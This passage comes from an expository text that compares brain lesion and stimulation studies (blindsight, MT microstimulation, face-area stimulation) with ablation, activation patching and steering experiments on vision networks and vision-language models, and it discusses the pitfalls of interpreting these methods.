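Damage to V1 on one side of the brain usually leaves a person blind in all or part of the opposite half of the visual field. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported tests of D.B., who had lost part of his right V1 in an operation. When they asked him to guess, he could point to lights in his blind field and tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, though he said he saw nothing. Weiskrantz called this *blindsight*.

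Campion, Latto and Smith argued in 1983 that such results might come from light scattering into the sighted field, islands of surviving cortex, or faint conscious vision that patients hesitate to report. Weiskrantz tested the first possibility by placing a light on the natural blind spot in D.B.'s eye, where there are no receptors. Light should have scattered into the sighted field from there too, but D.B. could no longer detect the target. This control doesn't rule out faint conscious vision, and researchers still disagree about whether blindsight is wholly unconscious.

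V1 might be part of the immediate basis of seeing, or it might only supply input to the areas that are. Losing V1 would cause blindness in either case. Crick and Koch proposed the second view, while Victor Lamme holds that conscious vision depends on signals returning to early visual areas, including V1.

If a patient could see something without V1, that would support the view that V1 only supplies signals to later visual areas. In 1993 Barbur and colleagues reported that G.Y., who had lost most of V1 on one side as a child, was aware of fast movement in his blind field. The motion area MT, which receives some signals that bypass V1, responded to the movement. But G.Y. sometimes described these experiences as a feeling that something had moved, not as sight, and his brain had had decades to adapt. His case makes it doubtful that all visual awareness requires V1, but it can't settle whether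 V1 contributes to ordinary seeing.

Five patients with partial blindness from brain damage illustrate the problem. Sanchez-Lopez, Savazzi and colleagues (2019) tested them in *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients*. Three had lesions that included V1. The other two had damage to the optic radiation, the fibres that carry signals from the LGN to V1, and their clinical descriptions don't list V1 among the damaged areas. Cutting V1's input and destroying V1 produce the same kind of blindness, which is expected on either account.

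Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues showed the patients two striped patterns at once, one in the blind field and one in the sighted field. The left pattern flickered at 11 hertz and the right one at 13, so the researchers could separate the responses in scalp recordings by their frequency. Patients attended to one side at a time and pressed a key when the stripes there briefly tilted. They never responded to tilts in the blind field and reported no sensation from them. Yet attending to the unseen pattern strengthened the brain's response to it, mostly over the undamaged hemisphere. The patients weren't asked to guess when they saw nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had blindsight.

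### What to put in place of the missing activity

Researchers who ablate part of a network know exactly what they removed, and the remaining weights stay as they were. But the later layers still need some number as input, so researchers have to decide what to substitute. Let *a(X)* be the activity of a unit or attention head on image *X*. The three usual choices are

*zero ablation: a(X) → 0*

*mean ablation: a(X) → E[a(X)]*

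*resample ablation: a(X) → a(X′)*

where *E[a(X)]* is the average over many images and *X′* is another image chosen at random.

Suppose half of all images contain a dog, and a unit's activity is 12 for those and 10 for the rest. Setting the unit to 0 removes the information about dogs, but it also gives later layers a value they have never received. Those layers may then fail at tasks unrelated to dogs. Setting the unit to its mean of 11 removes the same information and disturbs the network much less. Resampling also removes the information. It always gives a realistic value, 10 or 12, but half of the time the value is wrong for the current image, so later layers receive false information about whether the image contains a dog.

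*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive in language models, because the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance when they used it. However, in convolutional networks trained to classify small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because units after a ReLU often output zero. If a unit's activity is 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the others, its mean is 1, a value it never takes.

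*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to avoid an arbitrary choice of replacement value by searching for the best constant to substitute. The remaining damage should then come from the loss of information, not from an unsuitable replacement. Even so, a claim that a network needs a unit is incomplete unless it includes the value used to replace that unit's output.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

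Two studies from 2018 seemed to have conflicting findings about whether networks need their selective units. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, measured as the difference between mean activations divided by their sum. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network for small photographs, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, and that interpreting networks through them could be misleading.

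Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but also measured accuracy for each class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

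The results are compatible because overall accuracy averages over classes. With equal numbers of test images in each of *K* classes,

*overall drop = (drop₁ + drop₂ + … + drop_K) / K*

If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 23 points on one of 365 classes, average accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by half a point on every class reduces the average by 0.5 points, and so appears eight times as important. Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that selective units mattered less for overall accuracy, but found that they mattered more for the class each affected most.

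Even if a lesion causes errors at random, the largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will be above zero, so its size alone is weak evidence. The damaged classes usually matched the images that activated the unit, which is stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by over 40 after ten, while removing the same numbers of random units made almost no difference. Information about a kind of place is therefore spread over a fairly small group of units in the layer.

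*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out a limit of both studies. Removing a unit from a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units to learn the task.

### Faces and objects in networks

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, looked for a double dissociation inside one network. They trained it to identify faces and categorise objects, with no instruction to keep the tasks apart, then ranked its filters by their importance to each task. Lesioning the highest-ranked filters for either task mainly impaired that task. Training had produced partly separate systems, but the filters of both lay in the same layers, so a double dissociation in a network can occur between groups of units at the same stage.

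Ranking filters by how much damage their removal causes gives different results from ranking them by what they respond to. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, Lado and Dobs (2025) returned to this network and compared four measures of face selectivity with the lesion ranking in its last convolutional layer. The strongest correlation between any of the measures and the lesion ranking had an absolute value of 0.29. They also trained a linear decoder to tell 100 people apart using 96 filters chosen by each measure, and it did about equally well with every set. Face identity could therefore be decoded from many filters that varied widely in their importance to the network.

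Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, measured a similar dissociation. They used an AlexNet trained without labels to distinguish photographs from one another. They identified units selective for faces, scenes, bodies or written words, using the kind of test images that neuroscientists use to find face areas. They also trained a linear readout for 1,000 categories, and its top five answers included the right one 61.5% of the time. Then they set all the units selective for one domain to zero.

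| Lesion | Change for the ten categories that depended most on face units |
|---|---|
| Face-selective units | −53.2 points |
| Scene-selective units | +2.4 points |

Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories with one set of images and measured the damage with another, so picking the worst cases doesn't explain the contrast. They report similar patterns for the other domains. Lesioning the same number of randomly chosen units did not produce these category-specific losses.

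The training images had no class called "face". Surprisingly, lesioning the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The name "face units" describes what the researchers used to find them, but the network used their activity for more than faces.

The difficulty of interpreting damage to V1 and P.S.'s lesions also arises in an artificial network, where every connection is known. Prince and colleagues silenced the face units in the first five ReLU layers and left the sixth intact. The sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply relative to its response to other categories. The resulting loss of recognition alone would not have shown whether the damaged layers held the face representation or supplied input to the layer that did.

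### Removing parts of vision transformers

Vision transformers often keep working after large ablations. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) tried to improve the image representations of CLIP models by removing attention heads they didn't need. The method removed 31% of the heads in the base model, 34% in the large one and 40% of the 512 heads in the largest. It removed more heads from the early and late layers than from the middle ones.

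The researchers take this as evidence that larger models have more redundant heads, but they also describe the removed heads as detrimental. Removing a redundant head changes little because other heads perform the same useful function, while removing a detrimental head improves the result. A head that harms one task may still help with another, so the percentages don't show that 40% of a large model's heads are useless.

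The importance measured by ablating a head also depends on the parts of the network that come after it, so it is not a fixed property of the head. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) studied transformers trained on video by removing a head and measuring the change in the residual stream at two points, just after the attention step and after the MLP in the same block. The change after the MLP was among the best predictors of how important the head was. Disabling the MLP's output substantially changed how some heads in the block ranked in importance.

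### Restricting communication during training

All these ablations damage a network that learned with the missing part in place. Murphy instead restricted how much information patches could exchange while the network was learning. His small transformer has 36 attention heads. He put a bottleneck after each one, which encoded the head's message as a noisy signal and decoded it before adding it to the residual stream. Training minimised

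*classification loss + β × total information cost*

The penalty is an upper bound on the information in the messages, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A larger *β* penalizes communication more heavily. Murphy trained a separate model for each value of *β*, and the models ranged from unrestricted communication to almost none.

Accuracy fell gradually as communication decreased. The unmodified model reached 78.2%, and models with bottlenecks but no penalty came within about one percentage point of that. Accuracy was roughly 72% to 73% at around one nat per patch, and 70% to 71% at one nat for every ten patches, which was still slightly above the 69.2% of the model with no attention. Over much of the range, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the information doubled.

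Attention had a larger effect on individual patches. Murphy treated each patch's output as a vote for a class. Without attention, the votes for one photograph were often spread over an effective number of more than 50 classes, though averaging them still usually gave the right class. Attention between patches made the votes less spread out, but for most images the models with and without it gave similar answers.

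Only one head transmitted anything appreciable at *β* = 10, but 4 did at *β* = 4, 14 at *β* = 1, and all 36 at *β* = 0.01. In three models trained separately at *β* = 10, the one active head appeared to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this in one of the models by pasting copies of a patch elsewhere in the same picture. The head's message changed more as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64.

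The head is in the last of that model's 12 blocks. Murphy compared it with heads in a model with *β* set to 1 and found a partial match in the seventh block. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which block carries this content.

The difference of nine percentage points between the end models measures how much attention helps a network that can learn to use it, not how much an ordinary trained network relies on it. The model without attention learned to get as much as it could from each patch alone, whereas a model that lost its attention after training would have no chance to adjust.

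### Redundancy and compensation

Parts of a network can compensate for one another in several ways that single ablations don't distinguish. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows one of these ways in models that answer questions about images. It identified heads that favour the answer expected from general knowledge over the one in the picture. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 such heads changed many answers. For 85.5% of those answers, removing any single head was not enough to change them. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

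This could happen even if the 21 heads don't hold copies of the same thing. Suppose the expected answer leads by 3 points and each head adds 0.2. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.8, but removing all 21 subtracts 4.2 points and reverses the answer, though no head has replaced another in either case. The measurements partly fit this explanation, since removing single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

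True compensation requires the effect of one part to depend on whether another is present. Let *D(A)* be the damage from removing part A. If

*D(A and B) > D(A) + D(B)*

then each part limits the harm from losing the other. Researchers have found that later components in language models partly restore the output after an ablation, which they call self-repair or the Hydra effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) looked for it in a vision model that combines attention with another way of passing information between positions. Removing a block also changes the size of the activity that later blocks receive, which might produce an apparent interaction by itself. As a control, the researchers made changes of the same size at the same place that bore no relation to what the block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not just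 on the size of the change.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair in language models comes from heads that already oppose others in the intact model. Suppose head A adds 3 points to an answer's score and head B always subtracts a third of whatever A adds, so the total is 2. If an experimenter removes A but holds B at −1, the total is −1. If B can respond, its contribution changes to 0, and the total is 0. The one-point difference looks like repair, but it arises only because B has nothing left to oppose.

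Some training methods, such as dropout, encourage networks to store copies of the same information in several units. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so a network does better if no single unit is indispensable. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that had memorised its training images could withstand dropout by copying information into several units, but would make only as many copies as the dropout rate required. Networks trained with dropout on scrambled labels tolerated ablations up to about that rate. Beyond it, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on the true labels.

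If two groups of units each hold the actor's identity and the output can use either, removing one group doesn't change the output. A researcher who removed each group separately would conclude that the network needed neither. Removing both at once would reveal the mistake. But the largest CLIP model has 512 heads, so there are 130,816 pairs to test, and even testing them all would miss information that three heads each hold.

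## Evidence from stimulation and activation patching

A lesion can show that a system needs certain activity, but not what that activity represents. A better test of what it represents is to produce the activity without its usual cause. If a group of cells signals leftward motion, stimulating them should make a monkey report leftward motion more often.

Physiologists insert activity into brains with weak electric currents. In networks, researchers patch in activity from another image or add a calculated vector. A success shows that the inserted activity is enough to change the answer while the rest of the system operates as before, though the same insertion might work just as well somewhere else.

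### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

Area MT suits stimulation experiments because over 90% of its neurons are selective for the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions. A small current therefore activates a group of cells that signal roughly the same direction.

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990), monkeys watched a patch of moving dots for one or two seconds. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest jumped about at random. The percentage that moved together is called the correlation. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights.

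The researchers first injected a toxin that destroyed two to three square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. The monkey then needed a motion correlation three to eight times higher than before to get 82% of its answers right in the opposite half of the visual field. Its ability to judge the angle of stationary stripes did not change. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, had a permanent but milder deficit, so other pathways could partly compensate for the loss.

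Newsome and colleagues point out that the effects of these lesions also fit an extreme alternative, in which MT only provides general excitation to another area, which carries the direction signals. Their recordings count against this alternative. They calculated how accurately an observer could judge direction by comparing the responses of one MT neuron with those of a hypothetical neuron that was identical except that it preferred the opposite direction. For one neuron, this observer would have reached 82% correct at a correlation of 4.4%, while the monkey needed 6.1%.

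Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, placed an electrode among cells with a shared preference and matched the dots to those cells. On half of the trials, they applied 10-microamp pulses 200 times a second while the dots were visible. They reported that stimulation made the monkeys choose the cells' preferred direction more often. A general drive from MT would not predict a shift whose direction depends on where the electrode is.

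Physiologists can express such a shift as an amount of real motion. Suppose the monkey's choices follow the curve

*P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·C + b·S))*

where *C* is the correlation in percentage points, positive for motion in the preferred direction and negative for the opposite direction, and *S* is 1 with the current on and 0 with it off. The current is then worth *b/a* points of correlation. With invented values of *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 2, it would raise the choice of the preferred direction from 50% to 88% when all the dots move at random. Dots with a correlation of 10% would have the same effect.

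The size of the shift varied greatly between electrode positions, even though MT cells are consistently selective. *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* tested 102 sites in three monkeys and found that the effect depended on how strongly the cells at a site were also tuned to binocular disparity, a cue to depth, although the monkeys had to judge only direction. The direction that cells prefer is therefore not enough on its own to predict how much the brain relies on them.

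### Does the current change what the monkey sees?

A monkey's eye movement reports a decision, and the current could have changed the decision without changing the percept. Response times don't distinguish these possibilities. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) found a similar pattern when they stimulated the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) at sites where cells stayed active while a monkey prepared an eye movement to a remembered place. Choices towards that place became more common and faster. Stimulating an area that holds a planned response can therefore also shift choices.

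When monkeys can choose among more than two answers, stimulating different areas affects their choices differently. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, stimulating MT led monkeys to report a direction midway between that of the dots and the one the stimulated cells preferred. When the researchers stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the monkeys sometimes reported the direction of the dots and sometimes the one the cells preferred. One explanation is that MT contributes to an estimate that combines several signals, while the prefrontal cells add support for a competing answer. That makes MT the better candidate for a sensory representation, although a later area could do the averaging.

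Another approach uses dots moving left and right, which can look like the front and back of a transparent rotating cylinder. The direction in which it appears to turn is ambiguous because it depends on which dots seem nearer. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* explains that adding a signal for rightward motion at every depth, or for "near" regardless of motion, should not favour either rotation. Only cells that combine direction with depth could do so, and the experiment found that such cells in MT help to resolve the ambiguity. This makes it less likely that the stimulating current merely biases the monkey towards one response.

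Stimulation also has such specific effects in MSTd, an area next to MT. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes an MSTd site whose cells preferred clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Electrical current at this site biased a monkey's judgements towards "clockwise" in one task and "rightward" in another.

### The case for MT as the site of seen motion

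Evidence that people need MT to see movement comes mainly from a patient known as L.M. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues reported that she had lost most of her motion vision after damage to both sides of her brain, in a region that includes the human counterpart of MT. Tea looked frozen as she poured it. People seemed to be in one place and then another, without moving between them. She could still see colours and shapes and detect some slow movement.

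L.M.'s damage extended beyond MT, so her case can't show that losing MT alone has this effect. Stimulating MT in people who can describe what they see would help, but Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, noted that nobody had specifically investigated the area this way. They found only one study in which patients reported moving spots of light during stimulation, but most of the electrodes were outside MT, and the patients' eye movements might have caused the apparent motion.

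Block claims that activity in MT is the basis of experienced motion only while signals return to MT from other areas. Microstimulation doesn't test this condition well, because the MT cells that the current activates also send signals to other areas, which can send signals back. The experimenter therefore triggers this feedback along with the local activity.

An experiment by Hedges and colleagues (2011) directly challenges the idea that MT is the bridge locus for motion. They used displays in which small patterned elements drifted in one direction while the group as a whole moved in another. The responses of MT neurons in monkeys depended on the local drift, not on the group's movement. People who watched similar displays saw the group's movement and were poor at judging the local drift. Movshon concludes that MT cannot be the only bridge locus for motion. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain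 because the neural recordings and the perceptual reports came from different species. MT might also be the site for local motion while another area serves global motion, but then even a single visual attribute would have more than one site.

### Faces that change and faces that appear

People can describe what happens when a current reaches their visual cortex. Most are epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in place.

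In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated a pair of electrodes over two face-selective regions in one patient's right fusiform gyrus. The patient said that the faces of people in the room changed, as if they had turned into someone else, but objects looked the same. Faces did not change when the researchers only pretended to apply the current, or when they stimulated nearby electrodes that weren't selective for faces. The current had no significant effect on the patient's ability to name famous faces in photographs, so it could change how a face looked without preventing recognition.

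Gerwin Schalk and colleagues (2017) reported a different effect in another patient. When they stimulated face-selective sites, he saw an illusory face on whatever he was looking at, including a box. When they stimulated nearby colour-selective sites, he saw rainbows. He reported no other changes in the object. Decoders can often recover information about objects from face-selective regions, but the researchers took his reports as a warning against assuming that the brain uses everything that can be decoded there.

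That warning is reasonable, but finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one. Representing a box might require a fine pattern of activity across many cells, and a current that drives all nearby cells together can't produce such a pattern.

Other patients' reports vary. Cicmil and Krug describe one study in which stimulation at two thirds of face-selective sites either evoked face-related hallucinations or disrupted the naming of familiar faces. In another study, current from an electrode over the fusiform face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light. The studies that reported complex images mostly used about 50 pulses a second, while more recent ones that found only simple spots used 200. Patients may also differ in how their cortex is organised. Neural responses and patients' reports matched most closely for colour. One patient saw "blue, purple" when a site was stimulated,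 and recordings from the same electrode then showed the strongest response to that colour.

These experiments are evidence that activity in the fusiform gyrus can cause a face percept in an otherwise intact brain, but they don't show that the percept forms there. The stimulating current may act through other areas connected to the gyrus, and the patient P.S. had lost the ability to recognise faces although her right fusiform gyrus still responded to them.

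### How activation patching works

Activation patching replaces the electric current with activity from the network's own run on another image, the source. During a run on the target image, the researcher replaces part of the activity at one layer:

*hᵢ(target) ← hᵢ(source)*

Here *hᵢ* is the vector for token *i* at that layer. If the network's answer moves towards the one it gave for the source image, the difference between the two versions of *hᵢ* affects the answer.

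Patching has two advantages over microstimulation. The inserted vector is a pattern the network produces, at least for the source image, and the researcher knows exactly which numbers changed. Patching a complete cut always succeeds, so the informative patches cover only some of the tokens or part of each vector.

### Patching a network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer. They took a 12-layer ViT-B/32 that had learned to classify photographs and trained it further to count from one to ten. The new images contained black squares one patch in size and black rectangles three patches long, all aligned with the grid that divides the image into patches. The model learned to count them without error.

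In the main example, the source and target images differ by one object. One image contains a square, A, and a rectangle, B. The other contains only A. Huang and Chang copied activity in both directions and measured how strongly the model favoured the answer "two" over the answer "one":

*D = score("two") − score("one")*

Copying the early-layer tokens at B's position from a source run that contained B changed the answer from "one" to "two", and copying them from a run where that position was empty changed it from "two" to "one". This is expected because tokens have exchanged little information by those layers, and the swap resembles adding an object to the image or deleting one.

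The result for A is more surprising, because A is in the same place and looks the same in both images. Yet copying its token from the two-object run into the one-object run in the middle layers changed the answer from "one" to "two". Copying in the other direction changed "two" to "one", even though the tokens for B were still in place. By the middle layers, A's token therefore contained information about the rest of the image that affected the count.

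Copying the CLS token flipped the answer only in the last layers. The probes gave a different picture:

| Layers | Object tokens: probe accuracy | Object tokens: patching | CLS token: probe accuracy | CLS token: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low | Swapping B flips the answer | Low | No flip |
| Middle | Rising, but below 90% | Swapping A flips the answer | Above 90% | No flip |
| Final | Above 90% | No flip | Above 90% | Flips the answer |

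So a probe decoded the count from the object tokens poorly in the layers where A's token had a strong effect, and accurately in the layers where copying object tokens had no effect. Huang and Chang conclude that decodability and causal influence are different. They suggest that attention in the middle layers moves information from the object tokens to the CLS token, where the answer is determined near the end of the network. They call this account preliminary.

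Part of the mismatch follows from the architecture. After the last block, the model's output depends only on the CLS token, so patching the object tokens there cannot change the output.

Another difference is that the probe had to recover the exact count, from one to ten, while the patch only had to push the answer from one number to the next. A rough signal such as "there is something else in the image" would be enough for that. Tests with more objects support this reading. When the source image contained three objects and the target only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer from one to two at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) but never to three. With four objects in the source image, copying the rectangle's token again raised the answer to two, at layers 6 to 8, but had no such effect from layer 9 on. Copying it together with the tokens of any two squares never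 raised the answer to four.

The low probe scores may also be due to overfitting. The dataset contained 1,000 images, with 750 for training. If the probes used the same split, and one token of each type per image, each probe had about 750 training examples with 768 numbers apiece. A linear probe can overfit with so few examples, even if the tokens contain the count in a simple form.

The network may use the CLS token in the middle layers even though copying it there does not flip the answer. Suppose the token's existing contents contribute 1 point to *D* for the two-object image and −1 for the one-object image, and later blocks add 3 and −3 respectively. Copying the token from the two-object run into the one-object run would raise *D* from −4 to −2. The answer would still be "one", although the network had used the copied information.

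Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and report that the pattern was general. But they tested only one trained model, on artificial images in which every object fills whole patches. In a photograph, one patch may contain several objects or only part of one, and tokens could begin to share information at a different point.

### How information spreads through a chart

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) used the same method on larger models. They asked three vision-language models questions about simple scatter plots, such as how many points there were or where the red square was. They then swapped tokens inside the vision network between pairs of plots and counted how often the model gave the answer for the source plot.

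At layer 0, swapping only the tokens that contained data points always worked for every model and question type. The plots differ only in their points, so swapping these tokens before the first attention step is equivalent to replacing one image with the other, as Tartaglini and colleagues note. The perfect score therefore confirms that the method works but provides little evidence about the model.

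In deeper layers, the points' own tokens generally lost influence compared with the whole layer, while the influence of the other tokens stayed about the same or grew. Information that began at the points had spread across the image, so distribution within a stage increased with depth.

Swapping the whole layer consistently worked better than swapping either group of tokens alone. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that success depends on an interaction between information in different places. A simpler possible explanation is that both groups of tokens carry the answer. A partial swap would then leave the later layers with two conflicting answers, and they may use the original one.

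Swapping a whole layer doesn't always replace all the visual information that reaches the language model. In LLaMA-3.2, one of the models, the language model receives the final output of the vision network together with the outputs of layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31. A swap at layer 20 doesn't change the outputs of layers 4, 8 and 16, so the language model still receives information about the target plot.

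The researchers also trained linear probes to find the coordinates of particular points. The probes were perfectly accurate in the vision networks, even when the models gave wrong answers, but less accurate in the language models. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is the transfer from vision to language. For one model, however, the probe received all 1,601 tokens at once, so it could learn to locate a point by which token looked different, even if the network had not computed any coordinates. The vision network may therefore represent position in a form that this probe can use much more easily than the language model can.

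### Steering towards different kinds of concept

Instead of copying activity from one image, researchers can average over many and insert the difference that a concept makes. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected pairs of images with and without a concept such as "cat", "oil painting", "sadness" or "justice". For each layer, they calculated a vector from 100 pairs:

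*v = average of [h(with) − h(without)]*

and added it while the model described an unrelated image:

*h ← h + αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the addition and was usually 1. When the researchers added "fish" to a model's activity for a picture of a fruit bowl, the model described a glass that appeared to contain a fish.

Deng and colleagues tested six models and compared how evenly each effect was spread over the layers. Their index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. It is near 0 if one layer accounts for the whole effect and 1 if every layer has the same effect. The averages over the six models were:

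| Concept | Success rate at best layer | Evenness of success rate | Evenness of similarity in meaning | Evenness of word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.587 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.932 |
| Visual styles | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| Emotions | 0.754 | 0.341 | 0.052 | 0.899 |
| Abstract concepts | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.038 | 0.942 |

They conclude that models store knowledge of objects in particular layers but distribute abstract concepts across the network. Only the success rate, which counts how often the concept appeared in the description, shows a clear contrast. All four kinds of concept look concentrated when measured by the similarity between the description and the concept, and spread out when measured by the raw score of the concept's name.

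Even the contrast in success rates may partly reflect how strong the effects were. Suppose steering works at only one layer of a 30-layer model, but the judge counts 5% of descriptions as successes at each of the other layers. The index is then 0.72 if the success rate at the effective layer is 65%, but 0.89 if it is 25%, although the effect is equally local in both cases. Abstract concepts had the lowest success rates, so a few accidental successes would have made them look more distributed.

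The best layer for steering also depended on the concept. In the two Gemma models, steering worked best in the middle layers for emotions and near the end for abstract concepts, while objects had two peaks. Other model families had different patterns. All these layers are in the language model, because the vectors come from the last token of the prompt. The results are therefore evidence about where visual information can influence a description, but they provide little evidence about which layer of the vision network represents a cat.

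### When the inserted state is unnatural

An electrode makes nearby cells fire together at a rate the experimenter chooses, which a photograph would hardly ever do. Patching has a milder version of this problem. The copied token occurs naturally in its own run, but it may form a combination with the other tokens that no image would produce. The counting experiment, for example, put A's token from the two-object run into a run without B. The model's response to such a contradictory combination may reveal little about how it processes real images.

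A partial patch mixes activity from two images, which makes it informative but also unnatural, so the problem is hard to avoid. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing pairs of images that differ in only one respect, as in the counting and chart experiments.

In the steering experiments, a strength of *α* = 5 was too high. The vectors still produced many successes in the middle layers, but the success rate collapsed in the last layers and the text was likely to become incoherent. Deng and colleagues also compared the effect of their normal vectors with that of actually showing the model the concept. The vectors accounted for 78% to 98% of the change in the concept's word score, which is good evidence that they point in a direction the model normally uses.

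The word score can mislead because it measures only how much the score of the word "cat" rises, while the model chooses words by comparing scores. An equal rise in every word's score would not change the model's choice. This could explain why, when experiments subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the models mentioned the object less often even though its score rose enormously. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model compensates by relying more on the image, but they could not confirm this from the model's outputs, and a general rise in scores would produce the same result.

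### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Researchers can replace just one part of a token, its component along a single direction, as Sanghavi did with depth. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that this can point to the wrong location for a representation, even though it seems more precise than replacing the whole token because it should leave the rest of the token unchanged.

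Three units are enough to explain the problem. Let *x* be 1 if an image contains a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that

*h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x*

*y = 2·h2 + h3*

The network's output, *y*, depends on *h3*. Unit *h1* also detects dogs, but it doesn't affect the output. Unit *h2* could affect the output strongly, but it is always inactive.

Suppose we copy the component along the direction that gives equal weight to *h1* and *h2* from an image with a dog into a run without one. The patch splits the increase equally between the two units, so both become 1/2, while *h3* stays at 0. The output is 2 × 1/2 + 0 = 1, which indicates a dog. Copying *h1* alone or *h2* alone would have had no effect. The patch has used the difference in *h1* to switch on *h2*, a pathway that is dormant for every real image. A researcher who relied on the output might wrongly conclude that this direction carries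 the information about dogs.

Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in language models, both in a task about identifying the right name in a sentence and in recalling facts. The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, since the search picks up dormant pathways along with real ones. Makelov and colleagues also described a case where patching a direction agreed with other evidence about how the model works, and they recommended checking for such agreement.

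In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it would rule out good explanations, because even an intuitively correct one can involve a direction with a component that doesn't affect the output. They also attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches, but thought the examples had still helped the field.

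This reply doesn't affect the three-unit case, which follows from arithmetic. Researchers still dispute how often trained networks behave like it and how to recognise when they do. A sensible precaution is to check whether each of the two parts of a direction varies and has an effect on its own. In the example, *h2* never varies between images, which reveals the dormant pathway.

### Finding a site and editing it

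If patching finds where a network stores something, changing the weights there should be a good way to change what it stores. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in language models in 2023. They used causal tracing, a form of patching in which researchers add noise to the words that name a subject, such as a person or city, and then restore the original activity one place at a time. The fact is presumed to be stored in the places where this best recovers the correct answer.

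Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of different layers to replace the fact with a new one. The tracing results were not useful for choosing which layer to edit, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

This does not make tracing wrong, because tracing measures which activity restores an existing answer, while editing tests where changed weights can produce a different one. An edit can succeed at an early layer because later layers pass the new content on, or at a late layer because it overrides the output of earlier layers. Makelov and colleagues proposed that an edit may instead work through a dormant pathway in a layer the network doesn't normally use for that fact.

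In 2023, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues traced where Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, stores knowledge of visual attributes such as artistic style. This knowledge was spread across the part of the model that makes the picture, but in the text encoder, tracing pointed to the first attention layer. Editing that layer could remove a style or change an object. When they extended the work to newer models in 2024, including SD-XL and DeepFloyd, tracing no longer found a compact site, so they turned to directly changing the input to small groups of layers and observing the effect on the picture.

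## Evidence from timing and feedback

To test whether V1 does one job when a picture appears and a different one a tenth of a second later, experimenters follow activity from moment to moment, or disrupt an area for an instant and vary the timing. Lesions and microstimulation can't show this, because a lesion removes an area for good and microstimulation usually drives it for as long as the animal watches the screen.

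### The first sweep and the activity after it

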